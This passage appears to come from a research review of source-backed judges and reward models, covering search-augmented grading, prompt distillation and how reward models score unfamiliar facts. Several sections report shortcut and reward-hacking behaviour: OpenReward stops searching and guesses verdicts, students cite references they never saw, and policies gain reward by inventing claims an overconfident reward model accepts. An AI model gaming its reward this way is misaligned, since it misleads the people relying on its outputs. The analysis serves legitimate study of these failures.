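On knowledge tasks, the judges that did best from memory tended to gain the least from a reference. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 94.9%, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 76.6% to 90.7%, slightly above GPT-5.2's accuracy with the same reference. This is partly because a judge near 100% has little room to improve. The reference removed about 40% of errors for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o. It removed 60% of Qwen3-14B's errors but only 9% of Kimi K2.5's, so judges also differ in how well they use a reference.

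This matters for distillation because the supervisor is usually the more knowledgeable model. A supervisor like Claude Opus 4.7 might gain only 3 points from its sources, while a small reward model trails it by far more than that. Most of what the small model lacks is then knowledge that the supervisor had without the sources.

Other ways of helping the judges had much less effect. Huang and colleagues had each judge write its own grading criteria before choosing, which changed the accuracy of four judges by less than 1.3 points and lowered Kimi K2.5's by 9. Turning step-by-step reasoning on or off changed accuracy by less than 2 points in the models they tested. Neither method gives the judge new facts, so the reference probably helped mainly by supplying content.

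These gains are probably inflated. Legal annotators used the reference answers to write the benchmark's rubrics, and the rubrics largely determined which answer counted as better. A judge with the reference answer therefore had some of the information used to decide the correct verdict. A reference answer is also close to an ideal source because it is relevant, short and presumably right. Search results are usually worse, as the earlier results on political fact-checking suggest.

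### Judges that search for evidence

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, tested judges that had to find the evidence themselves. The answers were long, about 600 tokens on average, and covered general knowledge, scientific research and medicine. To avoid labelling by hand, Hu and colleagues had a language model write a question from a document and then answer it twice, with and without the document. They treated the answer written with the document as the better one.

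Letting the judges search raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 54.1% to 62.8%, Claude Opus 4.1's from 58.3% to 63.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 51.6% to 56.5% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 51.3% to 53.0%. These scores are low, since guessing between two answers would give about 50%. On the medical questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the answer labelled as better only 33% of the time without search and 34% with it, so it must have fairly consistently preferred answers written without the document. Their style may have misled it, and some of them may have been better answers, since the labels are based only on how each answer was produced.

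Another judge did slightly worse with a search engine than with its own memory. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes RewardAgent, which adds checks on facts and instruction-following to an ordinary reward model's score. For the factual check, a language model finds the claims on which two answers differ, writes queries about them, gathers evidence from Google or its own memory, and scores both answers against that evidence. With GPT-4o mini as the language model, RewardAgent's overall score was 72.5% using memory and 70.3% using Google. With Llama 3 8B, the scores were 63.2% using memory and 62.5% using Google.

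Peng and colleagues suggest that the retrieved pages contained noise or irrelevant material, but they didn't test this. The difference may be due to chance. The overall score includes a test of instruction-following, where searching can help little, yet switching GPT-4o mini to Google lowered one part of that test by 10.6 points and raised another by 11.3. The clearest loss was on the knowledge questions of JudgeBench, another test of judges. GPT-4o mini's score on them fell from 68.2% to 60.7%, but Llama 3 8B's rose from 52.9% to 55.2%.

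The way the judge used its memory had a much larger effect. Peng and colleagues replaced the factual check with a single prompt that asked GPT-4o mini to score the answer directly. Accuracy fell from 73.1% to 54.0% on RM-Bench and from 68.2% to 52.9% on JudgeBench, although the judge had no outside documents with either method. It seems a model can hold a fact and still fail to use it when grading a whole answer. For the Tarnbrook pair, the better procedure would be to notice that the answers disagree about the year, and then ask when the institute was founded. If a reward model learned this procedure from source-backed labels, that would count as elicitation rather than absorption, because the model would be using facts it already held.

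### What the 17.7-point gain mixes together

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on giving tools to reward models, reported a much larger benefit. Its reward model, Themis, learned to call tools before scoring an answer. On 1,469 test pairs, Themis reached 93.3% accuracy and an ordinary reward model reached 75.6%, a difference of 17.7 points. Both models started from Vicuna-7B, an open language model.

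Most of that gain came from a translation tool. On the 300 pairs that needed it, accuracy rose from 33.7% to 90.9%, which accounts for 11.7 of the 17.7 points. Nearly all the rest came from tools for the calendar, the weather and running code. The two search tools, which are most like the pipeline's retrieval step, together lowered the overall average by about half a point. Wikipedia search raised accuracy from 92.6% to 93.3%, but Google search lowered it from 72.4% to 64.9%.

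The Google result depends on how Li and colleagues trained the model. When they trained a separate model for each tool, Google search raised accuracy from 65.1% to 76.1%. The 7.5-point fall in mixed training amounts to only ten of the 134 Google pairs in the test, and they attribute it to the variety of the data, especially from Reddit. The problem with the Wikipedia pairs is that the model without tools was already right on nearly all of them. GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers and the right ones came from an existing dataset, so the model may have learned to tell them apart by their wording.

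The average therefore combines tools that would pose very different problems for distillation. A reward model could in principle learn to translate from enough examples, but each question about the weather in New York on a particular day depends on a separate fact.

### Wrong and irrelevant sources

Li and colleagues also tested whether Themis's verdicts depended on what the tools returned. They altered the tool output for questions that Themis had judged correctly. For example, they changed the weather in New York from "Sunny" to "Raining", so that the answer that had been right was now wrong according to the tool. Themis's accuracy fell only slightly when scored against the altered output.

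A supervisor should follow its sources like this, but if it always does, search improves its accuracy only where the sources are right more often than its own memory. A search engine that returned the right fact 85% of the time would help a judge that is right 77% of the time from memory but harm one that is right 92% of the time, unless the stronger judge could tell when to distrust the page. Developers who use a very capable supervisor therefore need better retrieval to benefit from search, at least on questions the supervisor can already answer.

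Irrelevant passages cause a different kind of error. The benchmark in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* is unrelated to the other benchmark named LegalRewardBench. It always gives the judge ten passages, so it can't measure the gain from having sources, but it varies whether any of them are useful. In half the contexts, one passage supports the right answer and nine are distractors. In the other half, all ten are distractors, and the judge should prefer a response that declines to answer over one that guesses.

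Small models did badly at this. Ministral-8B chose correctly 59.3% of the time and Gemma 2-2B 61.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Training on the benchmark's own legal pairs raised these scores by only 2.6 and 1.8 points. The declining answers differed greatly in length from the others, which interfered with learning. After the researchers rewrote answers to make the lengths more similar, training raised the scores to 81.8% and 81.1%. The evaluation compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answers instead of asking for a verdict, so a large supervisor with a good prompt may well do better. Still, giving a judge the passages clearly doesn't ensure that it uses them.

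### What remained after training

Huang and colleagues then trained reward models in nearly the same way as the full pipeline, using reference answers as the sources. GPT-5.2 saw the reference answer and graded six answers to each query from 1 to 10, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair. One training set had about 6,000 pairs, and a larger one added 33,000 from judicial exams. Huang and colleagues removed examples that were very similar to the benchmark, then trained scalar and generative reward models to judge without references. The table compares these models with the same base models prompted as judges without this training.

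| Judge | Qwen3-8B, all tasks | Qwen3-8B, knowledge | Qwen2.5-7B, all tasks | Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no reference | 75.7% | 76.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| Prompted, with reference | 82.3% | 88.4% | 71.1% | 76.3% |
| Scalar, 6,000 pairs | 68.4% | 72.6% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Scalar, 39,000 pairs | 73.0% | 78.4% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| Generative, 6,000 pairs | 76.2% | 74.0% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
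| Generative, 39,000 pairs | 79.0% | 74.5% | 70.8% | 70.1% |

The best result with Qwen3-8B came from the generative model trained on 39,000 pairs, which recovered half of the overall gain from seeing the reference. On knowledge tasks, seeing the reference raised accuracy by 12 points, but the trained model scored 2 points lower than before training. It improved on the other four levels, including by 5 points on writing, where seeing the reference had slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy. The improvements therefore seem to come more from better judging than from facts learned from the references.

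With Qwen2.5-7B, however, the scalar model trained on 6,000 pairs matched the prompted judge given a reference on knowledge tasks, and beat it overall. The scalar model probably didn't improve by learning facts from the training pairs, because adding 33,000 exam pairs lowered its knowledge score. A preference for longer answers probably doesn't explain the knowledge gain either, since the better and worse answers to those tasks have nearly the same average length. Qwen2.5-7B may have been a poor judge when prompted, and training may have brought out knowledge it already had. On decision tasks, the better answers are almost twice as long on average, so a reward model could do well there by preferring longer answers.

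Huang and colleagues conclude that training gave limited and inconsistent gains, and recommend giving references to a strong general model instead. Their experiment can't show what the references contributed to training, because they didn't train a reward model on grades GPT-5.2 gave without references. The experiment also tests mostly new queries, where facts learned in training would help least.

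Hu and colleagues compared training with and without tools on the same 27,000 pairs. Training raised RM-R1, a seven-billion-parameter reward model without tools, from 54.2% to 68.0% on their test questions. OpenReward, their model of the same size with search, reached 91.3%. The two models also differed in their earlier training and in the rewards used to train them, so search may not explain the whole 23-point gap. OpenReward's search task was also unusually favourable, because its tools covered Wikipedia, arXiv and PubMed, and the questions came from the same kinds of collection.

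RM-R1's gain of 14 points shows that source-backed labels can improve a reward model that never sees a source. But every better answer in this dataset came from a model with a document, and the reward model may recognise such answers by their detail or phrasing. OpenReward took a related shortcut when Hu and colleagues rewarded it only for correct verdicts. It stopped searching and predicted the verdict directly, and its accuracy fell.

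## Whether training moves the content of sources into a model's weights

After Huang and colleagues trained a legal reward model on grades made with reference answers, it judged legal drafts better and legal knowledge slightly worse. Perhaps facts from a supervisor's sources don't easily enter another model's weights, or perhaps grades are a poor way to teach them. Experiments that give extra text to a teacher model and withhold it from the student help distinguish these explanations, although most of them train models to write answers rather than grade them.

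### Prompt distillation

Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, tried to put the contents of documents into a model's weights. Their method, prompt distillation, uses the same language model as teacher and student. The teacher has a document in its prompt, while the student has no document but has an adapter, a set of extra weights that training can change while the original weights stay fixed.

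Suppose the document is the Tarnbrook annual report. With the report in its prompt, the model writes many questions about it, using unusually random sampling so that the questions vary, and then answers them. Teacher and student both process each question and answer. As in Hong and colleagues' training of judges, the loss compares the two sets of next-word probabilities. It is the average over the positions i in the answer of

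KL( π_T(· | c, q, a_<i) ‖ π_S(· | q, a_<i) )

Here c is the document, q the question, a_<i the answer up to that point, π_T the teacher and π_S the student. After the words "The institute dates from", the teacher puts nearly all its probability on 1911, while the student spreads its probability over many years, so the loss is large. At most other words the two already agree, so the loss is close to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning treats every word of the written answer as the only right one, so it also trains the model to copy arbitrary phrasing, and it depends on the written answer being correct. In prompt distillation, if random sampling produces "1924", the teacher's probabilities at that position still favour 1911, and the student learns from those probabilities.

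Kujanpää and colleagues tested three models on questions about Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Each source had 1,000 test questions and about 200 documents. They generated 30 training questions for every test question. The table gives average accuracy over the four sources. Only the models in the last row could consult documents during the test, and they received the seven that a search ranked highest.

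| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.6% | 31.6% | 22.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.7% | 81.8% | 72.5% |
| Prompt distillation | 88.4% | 87.7% | 79.2% |
| Retrieval, no training | 89.2% | 90.1% | 86.8% |

So models can absorb the content of sources through training, and for the two larger models this worked nearly as well as retrieval. Eliciting what the models already knew can't explain most of a gain of over 50 points, because an untrained model can't recall what a particular customer wrote in a review. The exact gain is less certain, since the untrained models' scores depended on which model graded the answers. The form of the training data also mattered a great deal. When Kujanpää and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B simply to predict the text of the documents, it averaged only 47%.

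The models could also use the stored facts to answer new kinds of question, with some loss of accuracy. Questions in the HotpotQA test require facts from two different paragraphs, but the training questions covered one paragraph at a time. Prompt distillation raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 53.0% to 73.7%, compared with 79.5% with retrieval. Across the three models, it recovered 68% to 78% of the gain from retrieval. A model trained this way on the Tarnbrook report would have a fair chance of answering whether the institute is older than the First World War.

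A generative reward model could learn from the same loss, with the sources in its teacher's prompt and a critique in place of the answer. A scalar reward model learns only from grades, which carry much less information. A reward model that has stored 1911 must also use it when judging someone else's answer. Peng and colleagues' judge failed to use its own knowledge in this way until they made it check the claims on which the answers differed. Prompt distillation trained models only to answer questions, not to judge answers.

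A large supervisor could be another obstacle. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the training answers and supplied the teacher's probabilities for Qwen2.5-14B, the student's average fell from 87.7% to 84.0%. Kujanpää and colleagues suggest that the student spent its training imitating the larger model's style. But Qwen2.5-3B's average rose from 79.2% to 81.5% when the 14B model wrote the answers and the small model remained its own teacher. Developers of a generative reward model might similarly have a large supervisor write the critiques, then train the reward model to match the probabilities that a copy of it produces when given the sources.

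### What it costs to store a fact

Earlier results on fine-tuning were much less encouraging. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a language model on questions and answers and varied how many concerned facts the model didn't already know. The model learned the unfamiliar examples much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had known before, roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar examples learned. Stopping training early avoided most of this damage, because by then the model had learned most of the familiar examples but few of the unfamiliar ones.

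If reward models behave the same way, when developers stop training affects what the models learn. Early in training, labels on familiar queries would teach a reward model to use facts already in its weights. Later, labels on unfamiliar queries would add new facts and displace some of the old ones. Developers who keep the checkpoint that scores best on mixed queries could easily choose one that has learned almost nothing from the sources.

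Kujanpää and colleagues also measured damage to the model's other abilities. On six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama-3-8B's average from 38.3% to 31.9%, and prompt distillation lowered it to 34.0%. They reduced the damage by mixing general instructions into the training data and penalising the student for departing from the original model on them. With this change and 200 training questions per test question instead of 30, the MMLU-Pro average was 37.9%, and accuracy on questions about the documents rose to 90.5%, slightly above the accuracy with retrieval.

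Most of the damage can therefore be avoided, but doing so takes about 1,000 training questions per document. Fine-tuning that treated answers as fixed targets needed roughly ten times as many questions as prompt distillation to reach the same accuracy. The reward pipeline normally has one query, with a few graded answers, for each set of sources. Even at 30 questions per fact, a training set covering 50,000 facts would need 1.5 million queries.

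Measurements of model capacity confirm that a reward model has ample room for 50,000 such facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies. The models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit at 100 appearances. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models have a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, partly by training them on random strings.

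Giving the reward model enough repetitions of a fact is harder than giving it enough capacity to store the fact. If a query has eight graded answers and training makes two passes over the data, the model encounters the founding year 16 times, and most of these encounters only indicate whether some guess was right. Experiments on training from scratch may also be a poor guide to short fine-tuning runs. Kujanpää and colleagues used very large adapters. The one for Llama-3-8B has about 2.7 billion parameters if it covers every weight matrix in the model's layers. On either estimate of capacity, the contents of 200 documents would fill a tiny fraction of the adapter, yet accuracy kept rising with the adapter's size. The extra weights probably made the facts easier to learn in the time available. A probe on a frozen model has very few weights of its own, which is one reason to compare frozen and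 adapted detectors.

### Gains without any reference

The gains from prompt distillation were so large, and the questions so specific, that the facts must have come from the documents. Most experiments with privileged information report gains of a few points on general skills, and these gains are much harder to attribute. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of such a gain remains when the teacher has no reference.

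Zhang and colleagues had a student model write answers to maths problems, and a frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, supplied the target probabilities for each word. Normally the teacher would have a reference for the problem in its prompt. The researchers prepared six references for each problem, ranging from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace of about 4,900 tokens. They also added two controls, one in which the teacher had no reference and one in which it had the answer to a different problem. They trained the main student, Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,536 problems and tested it, without references, on 384 others. Before training, it solved 80.2% of the test problems.

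| Teacher's reference | Student's gain, in points |
|---|---|
| None | +1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | +1.67 |
| Correct answer | +2.41 |
| Short gist of the method | +2.15 |
| Key steps | +2.80 |
| Polished solution | +3.10 |
| Narrative summary | +2.54 |
| Full reasoning trace | +2.38 |

When the teacher had no reference, the student gained 58% as much as it did with polished solutions and about three-quarters as much as it did with full traces. The lead of polished solutions over no reference was 1.30 points (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41), but it is not statistically significant after correcting for testing six references. On 90 mathematics competition problems, the student gained about 4 points when its teacher had no reference, and none of the references clearly improved on that.

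A teacher without a reference could still improve the student because the two ran in different modes during training. The student wrote short, direct answers, while the teacher ran in thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The final test also used thinking mode. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training gave the student better access to reasoning it was already capable of. Their breakdown of the gains fits this explanation. With a teacher that had no reference, the student improved by 4.0 points on problems that the untrained model never solved in four direct attempts, and by 1.0 point or less on the rest. In thinking mode, the untrained model could already solve 62% of the problems it had failed to solve directly.

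The gain over the untrained model is therefore the sum of two effects:

A_ref − A_base = (A_none − A_base) + (A_ref − A_none)

where A is accuracy on the test, and the subscripts stand for the student trained with a reference, the student trained without one, and the untrained model. For the polished solution, 3.10 = 1.80 + 1.30. A study that reports only the left-hand side can't show that the student absorbed anything from the reference. Even the last term isn't a measure of absorbed facts, because here all the test problems were new, and the answer to one maths problem is rarely of use in another.

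The references did contribute something. In two single runs, Zhang and colleagues replaced the polished solution or the key steps with those of another problem, and accuracy was about 2 points lower than with the genuine reference. With a different model, SmolLM3-3B, the reference accounted for most of the gain halfway through training, which was 2.58 points with the full trace and 0.59 with no reference. By the end of training, however, every SmolLM3 student was 2 to 5 points worse than the untrained model.

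The text the student wrote in training had a larger effect than the reference did. When Zhang and colleagues let Qwen3-1.7B write long answers in thinking mode during training, its gains halfway through training turned into losses. The student of the full-trace teacher fell to 75.1%, about 5 points below the untrained model, although the problems and references were the same.

Developers would apply the reference-free control to a reward model by training a second one on grades that the same supervisor gave without its sources. Huang and colleagues' experiment lacks this comparison. The wrong-answer control would probably turn out differently for a supervisor that grades facts. A maths teacher can work through the problem and disregard a wrong answer in its prompt, but a supervisor given the wrong institute's annual report will usually give wrong grades.

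### When the student behaves as if it had the reference

Training with privileged information can also teach a model a habit that makes sense only when it has that information. *DAPD* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined student models that assert an unsupported answer and then construct a derivation as though the answer had been given. During on-policy self-distillation, the rate of such claims rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 outputs, averaged over five sizes of Qwen3. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell from 59.6% to 53.2%.

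Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference in information between teacher and student. To test this, they changed the objective so that the student's distribution also had a complete answer in its prompt, the one the student had just written. The late-stage rate of unsupported claims fell by 45%, and accuracy was 6.2 points higher. This supports their explanation, but the unsupported claims can't account for the loss of accuracy because they increased by only 24 per 10,000 outputs, about a quarter of a percentage point. Most of the harm must have come from less visible changes in how the student reasoned.

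A generative reward model with the same tendency would cite reports it had never received. This would be more serious in a reward model than in a policy, because the invented citation would support a grade that is then used to train the policy. Developers could check for this by counting critiques that mention documents the reward model never received.

### Learning procedures from a stronger model's actions

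Privileged information is more useful when it describes a way of working that applies to other tasks. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, studied agents that call software tools to complete tasks. In TravelPlanner the agent plans trips under constraints such as diet, and in τ-Bench it handles customer service for a shop or an airline. The researchers recorded successful runs by DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model, and turned them into hints. Each hint was a list of tool calls with their arguments, a list of tool names alone, or a summary that the model being trained wrote for itself.

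Their method, π-Distill, trains one set of weights in both roles. The teacher role receives the hint and attempts the task. Reinforcement learning makes its successful actions more likely, with a penalty for actions that the student role would find improbable. The student role learns to produce the same actions without the hint. The objective is

J = α J_teacher + (1 − α) J_student

where α sets how much of the training goes to each role. They also tried on-policy self-distillation, in which the student attempts the task itself and the penalty keeps it close to the teacher. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B on tasks outside the training set.

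| Training | TravelPlanner | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, no hints | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | 41.1% | 30.6% | 7.3% |

Plain reinforcement learning serves as a rough reference-free control, and training with hints comfortably beat it on TravelPlanner and the shop tasks. The airline figures are less reliable because that test has only 50 tasks and the results varied a lot between runs. The hints described particular customers and trips that did not appear in the test, so memorising them would have helped little. The agents must have learned procedures, such as looking up a customer's account before changing an order. Much of that skill came from DeepSeek V3.1,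 though, so the result combines the effect of privileged information with that of a stronger model.

π-Distill failed in several ways. When Penaloza and colleagues trained only the teacher role, using hints that barely changed its behaviour, the two roles became almost identical. The teacher learned to ignore the hints, and the agent did worse than with plain reinforcement learning. When they trained only the student role, hints that made the untrained model worse at the task also led to a poor student. In general, the further a hint moved the teacher's behaviour away from the student's at the start, the lower the final success rate. A Llama model with eight billion parameters failed every task even with the hints, and they had to fine-tune it on demonstrations first.

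In the reward pipeline, the supervisor finishes grading before the reward model starts training, so the supervisor can't gradually learn to ignore its sources. But a reward model without access to a document may assign a very low probability to a critique that relies heavily on it, and Penaloza and colleagues' results suggest that such critiques will be hard to learn from. The procedure of finding the claim that matters and checking it should transfer more easily.

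### Criteria that only the teacher sees

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of distillation to reward models in *RM-OPD*. They trained three generative reward models with seven billion parameters each, for mathematics, code and safety, on a total of 74,000 preference pairs, then used them as teachers for a single student reward model. The student writes a critique and a verdict on a pair of answers, and the teacher for that subject scores each word of the critique by how much more or less probability it assigns to the word than the student does.

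In an optional step called criteria context distillation, the teacher's prompt also contains written criteria for its subject, which the student never receives. The mathematics criteria cover the derivation and the problem's constraints, the code criteria cover whether a program works, and the safety criteria cover both harmful assistance and needless refusal. In an ablation, training with these criteria raised average accuracy over 12 sets of test questions by 1.70 points compared with training without them. Accuracy improved in all three subjects, most in safety.

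That is a modest part of the total improvement in the average, from 65.5% for the untrained model to 79.5% for the full method. The critiques also grew from an average of 3,488 tokens to 4,395 when the teachers had criteria, so the student may have become more accurate partly by checking more, whatever the criteria asked for. Testing a teacher with equally long but irrelevant criteria would help to settle this. Still, the ablation is direct evidence that a reward model can benefit from text given only to its teacher.

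The contents of annual reports are much harder to train into a model's weights than grading criteria. Three sets of criteria cover all 74,000 pairs, so thousands of critiques reinforce each set, and the reward model can tell from the query whether it is judging a proof or a program. If each of 50,000 training queries comes with its own sources, a fact such as the founding year of the Tarnbrook Agricultural Institute may matter for just one query. Prompt distillation stored facts of this kind by asking well over a hundred questions about each document and training the student on the teacher's probabilities for every word of every answer. A reward model trained on a few grades per query gets neither that many questions about each source nor those probabilities.

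## Reward models asked about facts they do not know

A reward model trained on a few grades per query will probably not learn most of the facts in its supervisor's sources, but it still has to return a score when an answer depends on a fact it hasn't learned. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what determines that score. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Their experiments on long answers cover nearly the whole pipeline. A checker labels answers using retrieved text, and a reward model learns those labels without seeing the text.

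### One guess for everything unfamiliar

When a pretrained model already links a query to its answer, fine-tuning can build on that link. Without a link, the model would have to learn each example separately, which is slow. Kang and colleagues argue that it can reduce its loss more easily by learning a single response that does as well as possible on all the unfamiliar examples together. They call this response an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

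P_unf = argmin_P Σ L( P, s_i ), summed over the examples (x_i, s_i) in D_unf

Here D_unf is the set of unfamiliar training examples, x_i is an input, s_i is its label and L is the loss. P does not depend on x_i, so the guess is the same for every input. They hypothesize that fine-tuning teaches the model this guess, and that the model falls back on it when a new query is outside its knowledge.

A reward model takes a query and an answer as input and is trained to predict a grade. When it cannot tell whether the answer is right, its best guess is the average grade, as derived earlier. The hypothesis adds that this average is taken over only the unfamiliar training examples. A reward model could therefore be trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers and still default to a grade near 0 or 1, if the unfamiliar answers were mostly wrong or mostly right.

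A reward model's default score for answers about facts it doesn't know is less certain when it is trained on preferences, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the level of the scores. If the model can't tell which answer is correct, it can lower the loss only by guessing from some visible difference between the answers, such as length. Kang and colleagues tested only reward models trained on grades.

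They measured how unfamiliar a question was by showing the pretrained model a few example questions and answers, then asking it the question and checking how well it did. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score was the negative log probability of the right letter. Their fine-tuning experiments counted a question as unfamiliar if it scored above 0.36, which means the model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, they sampled 12 answers and counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. The score was the number of wrong answers, so if the model gave the wrong founding year for the Tarnbrook Agricultural Institute 11 times out of 12, that question would score 11.

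### How the labels set the default

Kang and colleagues first tested models that answer questions. They trained one model on MMLU questions whose right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. They trained another on a set where the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model spread its probability over all four letters, and the second split it between B and C.

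A control on TriviaQA showed that the models could detect unfamiliarity. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned to questions at random, and its rate of "I don't know" did not vary with familiarity.

Reinforcement learning gave similar results. With a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, models guessed on unfamiliar questions. A random guess among four answer choices earns −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining. When abstaining earned 0 instead, the models abstained on these questions.

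The reward models were trained on answers labelled 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. In both versions of the training set, half the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one version and all wrong in the other. As test questions became less familiar, the scores moved towards 1 with the first version and towards 0 with the second, whether or not the test answer was correct. The scores therefore increasingly reflected the training labels instead of the answer's accuracy.

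These training sets are extreme. A supervisor that grades real answers will produce a mixture of labels on unfamiliar queries, and the hypothesis then predicts a default between 0 and 1. Kang and colleagues didn't test such a mixture in this experiment. They also used new questions at test time, so they didn't rule out that a reward model absorbs facts about its training questions. The results apply most directly to queries about unseen facts, the hardest of the four transfer cases.

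The result complicates the earlier suggestion of adding an answer written from the sources to each query's training examples. The reward model may learn 1911 from that answer. If it doesn't, the example trains it to give a high grade to a claim it can't check, which raises its default grade for every other unfamiliar claim.

### Labels from FActScore

Kang and colleagues' experiments on long answers used two tasks, writing a biography of a named person and describing the premise of a book or film. The labels came from FActScore, an automated checker that uses GPT-3.5 to break an answer into atomic facts (short statements that each make one claim) and checks each fact with the help of retrieved text. Each true fact added 2 to the answer's score, and each false one subtracted 3.

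FActScore was too slow and expensive to run on every answer during reinforcement learning, so two models were trained to replace it. The first split an answer into atomic facts, and the second predicted whether each fact was true. The total reward was calculated from these predictions, without retrieval.

Kang and colleagues built two versions of this reward model from Llama 2 7B, using 10,000 labelled examples per version for each task. Both versions used the same prompts and checker, but different models wrote their training answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for the standard reward model. Because GPT-3.5 had learned many facts that Llama 2 7B had not, some of its answers contained true facts that the reward model could not check. High labels on these facts should raise the default score that the reward model gives to unfamiliar facts.

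The conservative reward model was trained on answers from a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned for the task, with labels from FActScore. Because the two models started from the same weights, they were unfamiliar with the same topics. On those topics the answering model mostly invented details, which FActScore marked as false, so the reward model's unfamiliar training examples mostly had low labels. This lowers the reward model's default score on unfamiliar topics without anyone having to identify the unfamiliar examples.

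Kang and colleagues then tested both reward models on new answers that the policy gave before reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar topics, the standard model greatly overestimated the reward, but the conservative model did not. The team then trained one policy with each reward model, also starting from Llama 2 7B. The table shows the average share of facts that were true according to FActScore.

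| Training of the policy | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Then reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Then reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

After reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model, plot descriptions had roughly one false fact for every four true ones. After supervised fine-tuning alone, they had more false facts than true ones. Reinforcement learning with the standard reward model also improved on supervised fine-tuning, so that reward model's overestimates reduced the benefit of reinforcement learning but didn't eliminate it. The two reward models led to about the same number of true facts per answer, but the conservative one led to fewer false ones.

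FActScore supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation. If a policy learned to write claims that FActScore wrongly accepts, its measured accuracy would rise even though it had become no more truthful. A test with another checker or human readers would have been more convincing.

### Why overestimates do more harm

Kang and colleagues hypothesised that overestimated rewards harm a policy more than underestimated ones. An answer with a false claim should score lower than the same answer without it, which teaches the policy to leave the claim out. If the reward model accepts the false claim, the answer containing it scores higher and the policy learns to include it. They note that research on reinforcement learning from recorded data had also found that overestimated rewards were a common cause of failure.

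Suppose the policy writes eight answers about the Tarnbrook institute. All eight include the true claim that it taught agriculture, which is worth +2. One answer includes nothing else. The other seven each add a different wrong founding year, which is worth −3, so each totals −1 and the short answer is the best.

If the reward model wrongly accepts each false year with a probability of 10%, independently, the chance that it accepts at least one of the seven is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. The answer containing that year then appears to be worth 4 and beats the short one. If the reward model instead never accepts a false year but rejects the true claim 10% of the time, this can lead to a bad choice at most 10% of the time, when it rejects the claim in the short answer but accepts it in another. Rejecting the claim in a long answer only makes a bad answer look worse. When the highest-scoring answer is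 chosen from many, any overestimate can therefore lead to a bad choice, while most underestimates have no effect.

A default that applies to every unfamiliar claim has a similar effect. Suppose one of the seven long answers has the right year, 1911, and is therefore worth 4. A reward model that accepts every year scores all seven at 4 and picks one at random, which gives an average true value of −0.29. A reward model that rejects every year picks the short answer, worth 2. Neither model can identify the founding year, but rejecting every year loses 2 points compared with the best choice, while accepting every year loses about 4.3 on average.

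This asymmetry depends on the weights and on how often the policy is right. If a true claim earns +2 and a false one −3, a claim that is true with probability p earns 5p − 3 on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.6. If 30% of the policy's unfamiliar claims are true, each should earn −1.5 on average. A reward model that assigns unfamiliar claims a default probability of 0.7 scores each at +0.5, so the policy can raise its reward by inventing more. But if 80% of those claims were true, rejecting them all would be the worse mistake.

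*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* found that reinforcement learning with a general language-model judge raised the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. The judge's mistakes about unfamiliar facts could explain the increase, but the judge rewarded overall quality, so a preference for detailed or polished writing could also have contributed.

### What caution costs

The sample answers that Kang and colleagues printed show that training with the conservative reward model can remove true details as well as errors. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the policy with supervised fine-tuning alone named two sisters and the actresses playing them, but got one character's name wrong. After training with the reward model, the policy described a story about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. This avoided the mistake but left out the true detail that Lillian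 Gish plays Sarah. On average, the number of true facts did not fall. That may be partly because the policy gave little detail to begin with, since its fine-tuning targets were only the first sentences of Wikipedia articles.

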